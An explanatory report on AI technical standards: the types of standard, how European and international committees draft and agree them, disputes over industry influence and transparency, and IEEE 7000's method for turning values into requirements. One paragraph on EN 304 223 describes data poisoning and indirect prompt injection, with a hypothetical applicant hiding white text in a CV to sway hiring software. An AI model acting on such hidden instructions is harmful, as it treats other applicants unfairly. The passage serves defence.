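# Technical standards as a source of safeguards for AI systems used at scale

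## Technical standards and the safeguards they can require

A technical standard is a document, agreed by the members of a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or formats for repeated use. Some standards cover very little. AI Standards Hub's *Different types of standards* gives the example of A4 paper, whose format is based on a single ratio between the sides, √2 to 1. Others cover how a company should manage its effects on the environment, or how a laboratory should test a medical device. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence. Many of these call for safeguards, which are features of an AI system, or of the way people build and run it, that prevent or limit harm. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, safeguards could include a log of every ranking, a button that lets a recruiter overrule the software,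 and a rule that outsiders try to break the software before it goes on sale.

Technical standards, as distinct from professional or ethical standards, come from standards bodies, organisations that run the committees that write and approve them. AI Standards Hub's *Introducing AI standards* describes these documents as voluntary and based on consensus among interested parties. A firm can therefore ignore a standard unless a law, a contract or a customer gives it a reason not to.

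### Shall, should, may and can

What a standard demands depends largely on its verbs. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that European drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, uses these verbs the same way. Its style manual, reproduced in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, does not use "must" for requirements and reserves it for unavoidable situations.

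Some invented clauses for the hiring software show the difference. The provider in them is whoever develops the system and sells it under its own name. If the standard says "The provider shall log every rejection", a provider that doesn't do so can't truthfully claim to follow the standard. "The provider should keep the logs for two years" is advice, and a firm that deletes them after six months still conforms. "The provider may store the logs with another company" makes clear that this is allowed. "Logs can reveal patterns of error" describes a possibility and doesn't require or recommend anything.

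Drafters also classify each clause as normative, meaning it is part of what the standard lays down, or informative, meaning it is there to help the reader. Even excellent advice is therefore not binding if it appears in an informative annex. Readers who want to know which safeguards a standard requires can start by looking for the "shall" clauses.

### Five kinds of standard

The firm that makes the hiring software could follow several kinds of standards, which apply to different parts of its work.

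A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and checks itself. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Such standards provide organisational safeguards, such as a named person who answers for AI risk, a risk assessment, and a review that leads to changes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a work on AI auditing, likewise finds that management-system standards in general govern whether risk management happens but don't cover the results of testing the system. Two firms could therefore conform to the same standard and sell hiring tools of very different quality.

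Design-process standards specify which steps builders take and what record each step leaves. ISO/IEC 5338, for instance, covers the processes in an AI system's life cycle. The typical safeguard is a mandatory step, such as checking where the training data came from before training starts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which discusses ISO/IEC 5338 alongside other governance documents, calls these documents foundational but deliberately high-level. For example, they do not specify how to block an unsafe action by an AI system, so engineers still have to translate them into technical controls.

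A product or performance standard sets requirements for the system itself. One example is EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI models and systems. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), it groups thirteen principles into five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and responds to threats that ordinary software does not face in the same form. Two of these are data poisoning, where an attacker plants malicious material in the training data, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the system will read. An applicant could try indirect prompt injection on the hiring software by adding a line of white text to a CV. A product standard can require a defence against this, such as cleaning and checking every input. EN 304 223 is not purely a product standard, since some of its principles concern people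 and suppliers, such as those on raising staff awareness of threats and securing the supply chain.

Test-method standards say how to measure a property so that different laboratories get comparable results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, does this for the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into classes such as "interview" and "reject". *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts such documents on a separate layer below the standards that set requirements, because they specify how to check whether a system meets a requirement. The safeguard they provide is a repeatable check before release. However, a test method does not have to include a pass mark, and without one a firm can run the test correctly, get a poor result and still sell the system.

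Finally, interface and protocol standards specify how systems exchange information. ISO/IEC 25870, still in development in July 2026, will set out the data elements for reporting AI incidents. If employers, software makers and regulators all record the same fields, it becomes much easier to match a fault that one employer notices with the same fault elsewhere. Interfaces matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An initiative at NIST, a US government agency, covers agents' identity, authorisation and protocols. A standard here could require a payroll system to check which agent is making a request, and on whose authority, before acting on the request.

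Other sources classify AI standards differently. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, uses four categories, and the AI Standards Hub gives terminology its own category. Terminology standards prescribe no safeguards, but other standards build on them. For example, EN 304 223 uses the exact definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international vocabulary standard.

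### Who writes them

Much of the international work happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. This is the AI subcommittee of a joint committee on information technology run by ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. ISO says the subcommittee dates from 2017 and lists many outside organisations with access to its documents, including UNESCO, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry association known for AI benchmarks. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal.

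The IEEE Standards Association, part of the engineers' association IEEE, publishes the 7000 series of standards on the ethics of AI. One of them, IEEE 7001-2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test in autonomous systems.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, share a committee called JTC 21, which writes standards mainly to support EU law, especially the AI Act. Once the EU has formally cited a standard, a provider that follows it can be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. A third European organisation, ETSI, which began in telecommunications, wrote EN 304 223 and announced it in January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

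NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, has no regulatory powers and, unlike the other bodies, mostly issues voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from standards proper, which need consensus and the approval of a recognised body. NIST still has a good deal of influence on standards. It does research that committees use, sends experts to take part, and has begun to write what it calls zero drafts. To produce one, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, collects comments from anyone interested, and gives the text to a standards body as a starting point. In March 2026 it was working on two of the four topics it had first offered.

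*Notes from the AI Governance Center*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, mentions a Canadian database with 420 relevant standards and a British one with more than 500. SC 42 has produced far fewer, so most of the entries must come from other committees.

### Why AI ethics turned to standards

Mittelstadt (2019) reported in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. They had converged on a short list that closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, had settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of the conditions around them, which AI development lacked.

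A doctor and a patient want roughly the same thing, and the doctor has a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main duty to shareholders, and their work has no one with the standing of a patient. Medicine also has a long history of argument and scandal behind its codes (the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners), while AI developers come from many disciplines and share no settled idea of what a good developer does. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and policies that turn a principle into a decision about a case. AI had no method with a comparable record. A doctor can lose a licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working.

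The missing method bears most directly on standards. Two people can agree that hiring software should be fair but mean incompatible things by "fair", and the disagreement may stay hidden until someone has to write the requirement. Mittelstadt concluded that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rules people derive from it. Each step from principle to norm to requirement needs its own justification. He also cited a study which found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis he cited found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

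Standards seem to address some of these problems. Writing them gives people an opportunity to turn principles into requirements, and produces something an outsider can check. However, standards do not give a company and the people its software judges a common aim. Mittelstadt was not campaigning for standards either. His remedies included licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent ethical audits, and more attention to the ethics of whole businesses. He also warned against treating moral disagreement as a design flaw that good engineering can remove, a mistake that a careless standards committee could make. His paper is stronger evidence that something is needed to connect principles to practice than that standards are the right way to do it.

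Few AI-specific standards existed at the time. NIST noted in a plan from the same year that "serious work on AI-specific standards has only recently begun in earnest". The law has since developed, most obviously with the EU's AI Act, but it has a similar gap. Agarwal and Nene observe that such regulation may require a fairness assessment for a high-risk system without specifying the method or the benchmark. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, records and checks.

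### Why scale matters

Suppose the hiring software wrongly screens out one in a hundred qualified applicants because of how it treats gaps in employment. A recruiter with the same habit might wrongly reject a handful of people a year. If ten million qualified people apply through the software, it wrongly rejects 100,000 of them, all for the same reason, and an applicant turned away by one employer may face the same error at the next. But a better rule for employment gaps, made once in the design, also protects everyone who applies.

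A single standard can reach thousands of builders, including small firms where nobody on staff could devise a test for this kind of error. It also makes their work comparable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without shared methods, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove its system was adequate, and assessors would have to interpret different evidence from each one.

Standards spread poor requirements as widely as good ones, and a committee can only standardise methods that exist. NIST has sorted possible topics by how ready they are for standards. It considers terminology, testing methods, security, and transparency between the organisations involved ready now. Test datasets and energy use need more scientific work first. Explainability and the design of the interaction between people and AI in decision-making, which includes the recruiter's override button, need significant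 foundational work. SC 42 and JTC 21 still both had documents on human oversight in development in July 2026.

This raises three questions. How does a committee turn a value such as fairness into a safeguard that can be tested in a working system? Do standards spread good practice among the organisations that adopt them, or mostly the paperwork? Which decisions must people still make themselves, such as how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many?

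## How a committee drafts and agrees an AI standard

Most decisions about the wording of an AI standard come well before the final vote. The invented clause for the hiring software, "The provider shall log every rejection", would normally have to pass through a working group, a public enquiry and a vote of national standards bodies before it could bind a firm that claims to follow the standard. At each stage, someone can ask for a weaker version.

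### From proposal to publication

Before drafting starts at ISO and the IEC, a national member usually proposes a project and the other members vote on whether to take it up. For standards that support EU law, the European Commission sends a formal request, a process it described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and an amended one in 2025.

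JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee, gives each project to one of five working groups. One group handles risk management and quality management, and another handles datasets and bias. National standards bodies appoint the experts, but in a working group the experts represent only themselves and their employers. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, described the drafting stage for *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Shrishak said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the text from the start. A firm whose software already logs every rejection could offer its own rule, while a firm that records only monthly totals would offer something looser.

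The experts then comment on the draft, which can take a long time. In December 2025 the working group on risk management was finishing its review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on a single document, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The Commission had also promised to check, before the public enquiry, whether each draft it had requested could qualify as a harmonised standard. It had already asked for so many improvements to the working draft on cybersecurity that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

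During the public enquiry, national standards bodies make the draft available and collect comments. Anyone in a member country with a stake in the standard can take part without joining the national body. A union could argue that the logging clause should also cover applicants whom the software ranks too low for any recruiter to see. It would need to check its own country's closing date, because ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the official deadline.

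Normally the committee works through the comments, revises the text and sends it to a formal vote by the national members of CEN and CENELEC. If the vote succeeds, the two organisations ratify the standard and the national bodies publish and sell it. A standard that supports an EU law also needs an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the provisions of the law. The quality management standard, the first of the requested AI standards to reach the enquiry, was open for comment until 22 January 2026. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the EU cited this standard in the Official Journal on 14 October.

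ISO and the IEC use a similar sequence of working draft, committee draft, draft international standard and final text. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The European and international processes often overlap, since JTC 21 adopts some ISO/IEC standards and develops others jointly with SC 42.

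### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies say that they work by consensus. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the basic vocabulary of standardisation, defines this as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, so the chair of a working group has to judge how serious the remaining objections are and who is making them, rather than just count votes.

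The need for consensus gives a determined objector some power over the wording. Suppose two large software makers oppose logging every rejection because of the cost of storage. The group could decide that their objection isn't substantial and carry on, but it has easier ways to end the argument. It could change "shall" to "should", move the clause to an informative annex, add "where appropriate", or ask each provider to write its own logging policy and follow it. Any of these might satisfy the objectors, and each removes much of the safeguard. Supporters of a strict clause can hold out too, but a long deadlock may leave the standard with no clause on logging, which suits the objectors better than the supporters. When the standard supports a law, though, deadlock also hurts companies, because they lose an easy way to show that they comply.

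Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards focused on best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. He also said that standards bodies tend to specify a process more than an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. As ETUC described it in December 2025, the scope of the planned standard on bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. This wording gives providers and deployers (organisations that use the system, such as employers) a large part in defining the bias they have to treat.

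The Commission's checks, however, discourage vague wording. Its reviewers use a checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A vague clause can therefore settle a disagreement in the working group but cause problems later, when the Commission decides whether to accept the standard.

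### Skipping the formal vote

By autumn 2025 the European work was badly behind schedule. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, meant to make a set of key AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the enquiry on one of these drafts is positive, the standard can be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 addresses the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

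CEN and CENELEC justified the package by citing urgent demand for standards to help people apply the AI Act. They described the package as temporary and kept several of the usual protections. The working groups still receive the six drafts for information and final comments, and national members and other interested parties can still take part in the public enquiry.

Under the normal procedure, national bodies can see how the committee has responded to their comments before they vote on the result. The faster procedure removes that step. A body that finds one bad clause in a generally good draft can either oppose the draft and delay a standard that everybody is waiting for, or support it and hope for a better second edition. If the union's point about low-ranked applicants is correct, providers may spend years following a first edition that leaves it out. Using a small drafting group also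 gives the other experts in the working group less opportunity to change the text's structure, because the text is nearly finished when they see it.

The argument for the package is that a late standard helps nobody and an imperfect one can be revised once people have used it. It is less clear whether the package saves enough time. Commission representatives told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay, and skipping a vote doesn't fix that shortage. According to Napolitano, the draft on bias opened for public comment only in October 2026, when the target quarter had already begun.

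### NIST's attempt to consult earlier

NIST has tried to deal with the same problem earlier in the process. People it consulted repeatedly said that AI standards have to arrive quickly and have to draw on many kinds of people who don't usually attend standards committees, two needs that are hard to meet together. With its zero drafts, NIST does much of the consultation before a standards body opens a project, then submits the text as a proposal for a new standard.

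A committee that receives such a proposal has a text to start from, so a company's internal policy is less likely to become the default. The consultation is also much more open than JTC 21's drafting stage. Anyone can email NIST or offer to host a listening session, and submissions become part of the public record. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work.

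The process is open to the public only until NIST hands the draft to a standards body. NIST expects the text to change after that, and the body's members will make the changes under their own rules. Someone who persuaded NIST to include a strict clause on logging would have to join the committee, or find an ally there, to defend it. NIST also decides which comments to accept without holding a vote. In July 2026 its two pilot drafts, on documentation and on testing, were still in preparation, so it was too early to tell how much of the public's contribution would survive in a finished standard.

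### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people who write their AI standards. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings. So Corporate Europe Observatory looked for these people online, mainly on LinkedIn, where many members of JTC 21 openly discuss their work. It also studied public documents and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting.

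The group found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Those from American companies were concentrated in a few firms, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. Most European companies had only one representative.

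These figures are probably a fair guide to who talks about JTC 21 on LinkedIn, but a weaker one to who belongs to it. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work that civil servants and trade unionists may lack. The study also relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

A questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025 gave a different result. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the responses, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Part of the difference may come from the categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the other study. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results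 are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority of participants, and it later said that it held no official statistics.

How people behave in meetings may matter more than how many attend. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each and so place experts in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. If a chair takes agreement across countries as a sign of consensus, one firm's opinion could appear widely shared. Consultants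 add to the difficulty because they do not have to say publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

There is good reason to include many industry experts. The Commission points out that writing technical specifications requires technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of them. A committee without anyone who had built hiring software might demand a log that no system could produce. But the experts' employers will have to pay to meet any strict requirement, so it matters that other participants can recognise and answer a self-interested objection.

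### Who can read the result

Most standards bodies charge for the standards they publish. A rejected job applicant who wanted to know what the hiring software was supposed to record might have to buy the document, and a small software firm might need several. The bodies resist giving the text away mainly because they earn money from sales.

The Court of Justice of the EU changed the law on public access to European harmonised standards on 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety and on the release of nickel, and the Commission had refused. The Court held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Because people must be able to read the law, it found an overriding public interest in disclosure, despite the commercial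 interests of the standards bodies.

The ruling covers finished standards. The Commission argues that it does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, read the ruling more cautiously, noting in an April 2026 letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A citizen can therefore obtain the final logging clause for free, but has no established right to know who asked the committee to weaken it.

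### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman (case 1974/2025/MIK). The complaint was about the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC, because those two are private organisations. The group asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft the standards, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

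In an earlier answer, the European Commission (2025) had strengthened the complaint by telling the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies wrote or how they wrote it. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and found this position hard to reconcile with the case law. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court held that the Commission must subject the work on harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring".

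In its full reply, in February 2026, the Commission accepted a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers without a vote. The Commission refused to treat the committee like one of its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because the same rule would exclude any company that makes AI systems. This is a strong objection to banning people with an interest, but a much weaker one to making them disclose it, which is what the campaigners had asked of consultants. On disclosure, the Commission argued instead that it did not hold the experts' affiliations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

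Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the finished standards would face "meaningful substantive review" before it approved them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office made this advice the headline two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to follow such advice, so the campaigners gained official support for more openness but no right to the documents.

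### Are private bodies making public choices?

An older objection underlies the dispute about minutes. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), written when the Act was still a proposal, argued that companies would find it cheaper and safer to follow a harmonised standard than to interpret the Act's broadly worded main requirements. Much of the real rule-making would therefore happen in CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Consumer and civil society groups have few resources there, and the European Parliament would have no veto over the standards. Committees dominated by industry would thus make choices about values in place of elected lawmakers.

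Galvagna (2023) later reached a similar conclusion in *Inclusive AI governance*, writing that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards covered things like how easily a toy catches fire. A committee can get that wrong, but people broadly agree on what they want from a toy, and they agree less on how far a hiring system's rejection rates for men and women may differ. Anjinho accepted this part of the argument when she opened her inquiry, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

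During the enquiry, national consultation lets people well outside the committee comment on the draft, and national bodies vote on the result. But a person has to know that the draft exists, understand it and comment in time. Under the accelerated procedure, even a good comment may have to wait for the next edition.

The EU also funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the workers' body ETUC about €366,000, but this covers all their standards work, not only AI. These organisations do influence the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group that handles risk management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. However, the national members cast the formal vote, and the Commission acknowledges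 that long projects, high costs and a lack of specialist skills make it difficult for these organisations to take part.

The Commission's review is the most substantial safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard and has shown that it will object. It judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. Parliament and member states can also object formally after the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, but the Commission then decides what to do.

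This review works best where the law is specific. The Commission can check that a standard covers every duty in an article and that its tests are repeatable. But it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Where the Act asks only for an "acceptable" risk, many different answers could meet that requirement. The checklist also discourages committees from interpreting legal requirements in their standards. A committee that follows it may leave the hardest question, what counts as acceptable, to the company that sells the system. The replies therefore largely answer the charge that nobody supervises the standards bodies, but they do less to show that the right people are deciding how much unfairness or risk is acceptable.

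### The 2026 reform proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and let firms use interim documents to support their claims of conformity. It would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The first AI Act standard took less than three and a half years from the 2023 request to its citation, and people complained throughout that the work was late.

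The proposal also responds to several of the complaints about access and participation. It would write the Court's recent case law into legislation and create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free. European and national bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new requirements on transparency and accountability. How easily anyone could trace who changed the logging clause would depend largely on whether those requirements covered minutes and participants' affiliations. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the text.

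The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when no suitable standard is available. A public authority would then make choices such as the permitted gap in rejection rates, instead of delegating them. The AI Act already allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, but in its February reply to the Ombudsman it said that it had no plans to do so at that stage and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

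## Turning ethical values into engineering requirements

A standard that leaves "privacy" undefined gives little help to a provider that wants its system to respect privacy. IEEE 7000-2021 gives providers a process for working out what a value means for a particular system and turning it into requirements that engineers can build. IEEE published it in September 2021, after more than 30 experts held over 100 calls across almost five years. ISO and the IEC adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, using a fast-track procedure and their subcommittee on software and systems engineering rather than SC 42. The introduction to *Systems and software engineering* (2022) describes it as suitable for organisations of any size and all kinds of products, including AI systems.

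IEEE 7000 sets out a design process and leaves the choice of values to its users. The fullest accounts of its method, value-based engineering, come from Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler of the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna). Both helped write the standard, Spiekermann as vice chair of the working group and Winkler as a member. Their *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022) starts from the gap between principles and practice that Mittelstadt described. In their view, value sensitive design, an older approach that had produced more than 200 case studies, never gave companies a process they could follow consistently.

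Their best-documented case is a telemedicine start-up that planned to launch in Austria. Patients would video chat with one of its doctors, get a first diagnosis, and be referred to a specialist whom other doctors had recommended. The published accounts show most of the steps from one of the values at stake, patient privacy, to an engineering requirement.

### Describing the system and its suppliers

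The team first describes the system, the people it affects and the data it handles. Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar did this for the start-up, using a draft of the standard, in *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (2019). They listed direct stakeholders, such as patients, and indirect ones, such as specialists who get no recommendations. Because some harms appear only at scale, they assumed that the service had succeeded and that its referrals brought recommended specialists 30–40% of their business. They also assumed that more than 10% of patients would not speak German well enough for a consultation. The map of data flows, which was the important part for privacy, showed health data going from the patient to an online questionnaire and the start-up's doctors, and possibly to the video-chat supplier and a cloud host.

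The team also rates how much control the company has over each outside system, because the company may not be able to keep its privacy promises if a supplier can ignore them. The researchers rated the start-up's control over the data held by its cloud host as high, because it planned to audit the host regularly and revise the terms. They rated its control over the video chats as low, because the available suppliers offered only off-the-shelf contracts.

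In an earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) recommend including at least the direct suppliers in the analysis and checking whether the company can get access to the relevant parts of their systems. If a supplier refuses, the company may have to find another or build the component itself. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that this is hard for a start-up with a five-person budget. It would be even harder for a small firm whose hiring software runs on another company's AI model, since the firm could hardly build a replacement. The standard has annexes on control over outside systems and over AI systems, but both are informative rather than binding.

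### Collecting values from stakeholders

Next, the team asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each taken from a moral theory. The utilitarian question is what good and bad consequences the system would have if many people used it. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long term. The duty ethics question is which personal principles or values people consider so important that they would want society to preserve them. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

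In the telemedicine case, participants raised several aspects of privacy, including patients' control over their health data and their ability to stay anonymous to the doctor. They also noticed that video chat could improve privacy, because shy patients could ask about delicate problems from home. The virtue question led to quite different worries. For example, doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest, a concern that most lists of AI principles would not have suggested.

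Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want the Value Lead, a role the standard creates to guide the process, to stop existing lists of principles from steering the discussion. They support this with a comparison of students who analysed an indoor location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that the system's most essential value was helpfulness, such as getting an assistant quickly. Spiekermann and Winkler give no group sizes. Because the groups differed in two ways, the visit alone could explain the result, so the comparison supports talking to customers more than it supports withholding the list.

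### Sorting the answers

The Value Lead then identifies the values behind people's remarks. One participant in the telemedicine case wondered whether patients would lie over video to get a quick sick note, and whether this encouraged a lack of accountability. The researchers recorded accountability, which the participant had named, and honesty, which they inferred.

The Value Lead groups the results around core values, which people usually want for their own sake. Each core value has value qualities, the more specific ways in which the system could support or undermine it. In the telemedicine case, privacy was one of 14 core values, and its qualities included data security and anonymity. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the Value Lead adds the missing ones from law and philosophy. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides the right to move one's data to another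 service. Spiekermann and Winkler develop informed consent, another quality of privacy, most fully.

This work takes a lot of judgement. A Value Lead should know moral philosophy and understand both system development and the details of widely accepted values such as privacy and transparency. Few people have this combination of skills, and training is still modest. A project described in WU Vienna's *Value based Engineering Dissemination* led to a personal certificate from the Austrian national standards body. According to Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador*, candidates need 24 hours of relevant training or a year of relevant experience, and take an online multiple-choice test. The certificate is not specifically for Value Leads, but a multiple-choice test is a poor way to check whether someone can recognise that a remark about sick notes concerns honesty.

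### Ranking by company leaders

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The standard gives them seven criteria:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
- Leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own principles.
- The organisation respects any ethical principles it has already published.
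- It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Laws and human rights agreements limit the choice. Even if the shop's customers care more about helpfulness than privacy, the shop must obey data protection law. The leaders should also consider dropping the product.

The ranking can change what the company builds. In the telemedicine case, the researchers arranged the 14 clusters with the chief executive and recommended putting knowledge first. This would have made the service a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases. The doctors would have shared patient data, so privacy would have been one of the top five concerns. The chief executive preferred equality and chose a simple help desk that would refer any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist. The help desk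 would store as little patient data as possible, so the company would spend less on protecting it. Both plans were reasonable, but one person with a stake in the business chose between them.

To discourage leaders from ranking values to suit themselves, Spiekermann and Winkler say executives should not force a ranking through without the true consent of stakeholder representatives. Executives should also sign the priorities by name and publish a statement of them. These measures would make a self-serving ranking easier to spot, and perhaps embarrassing. However, Spiekermann and Winkler only recommend consent, and a company that selects the representatives can leave out its harshest critics.

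The paper also denies that ranking values means trading them off. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, it argues that some values are naturally higher than others. Respect between doctors, for instance, is higher than efficiency because respect is good in itself, while efficiency is good only as a means to something else. This ranking helps less when two values are both good in themselves, as equality and privacy arguably are. And if the money runs out partway down the list, the lower-ranked values go unmet, which is a trade-off in practice.

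### Writing the requirement

For each value quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. Spiekermann and Winkler's example for informed consent is that users must be able to consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. For the start-up, they suggested four:

- a meaningful and comprehensive description of what happens to the data
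- truly voluntary consent
- an easy way to decline
- measures to stop people consenting to things they do not understand.

Developers could still argue about what counts as "easy" or "understand". The authors therefore advise teams to add minimum thresholds that someone can test later, but they don't supply one for consent. A hypothetical requirement might be "After reading the consent screen once, at least 90 of 100 patients without legal or medical training shall correctly name everyone who will receive their health data." A tester could check whether the company meets this requirement. But a less ambitious team could have written 70, and the authors give no rule for choosing the number. They also allow requirements with adjectives such as "appropriate", so a team can avoid setting a number altogether.

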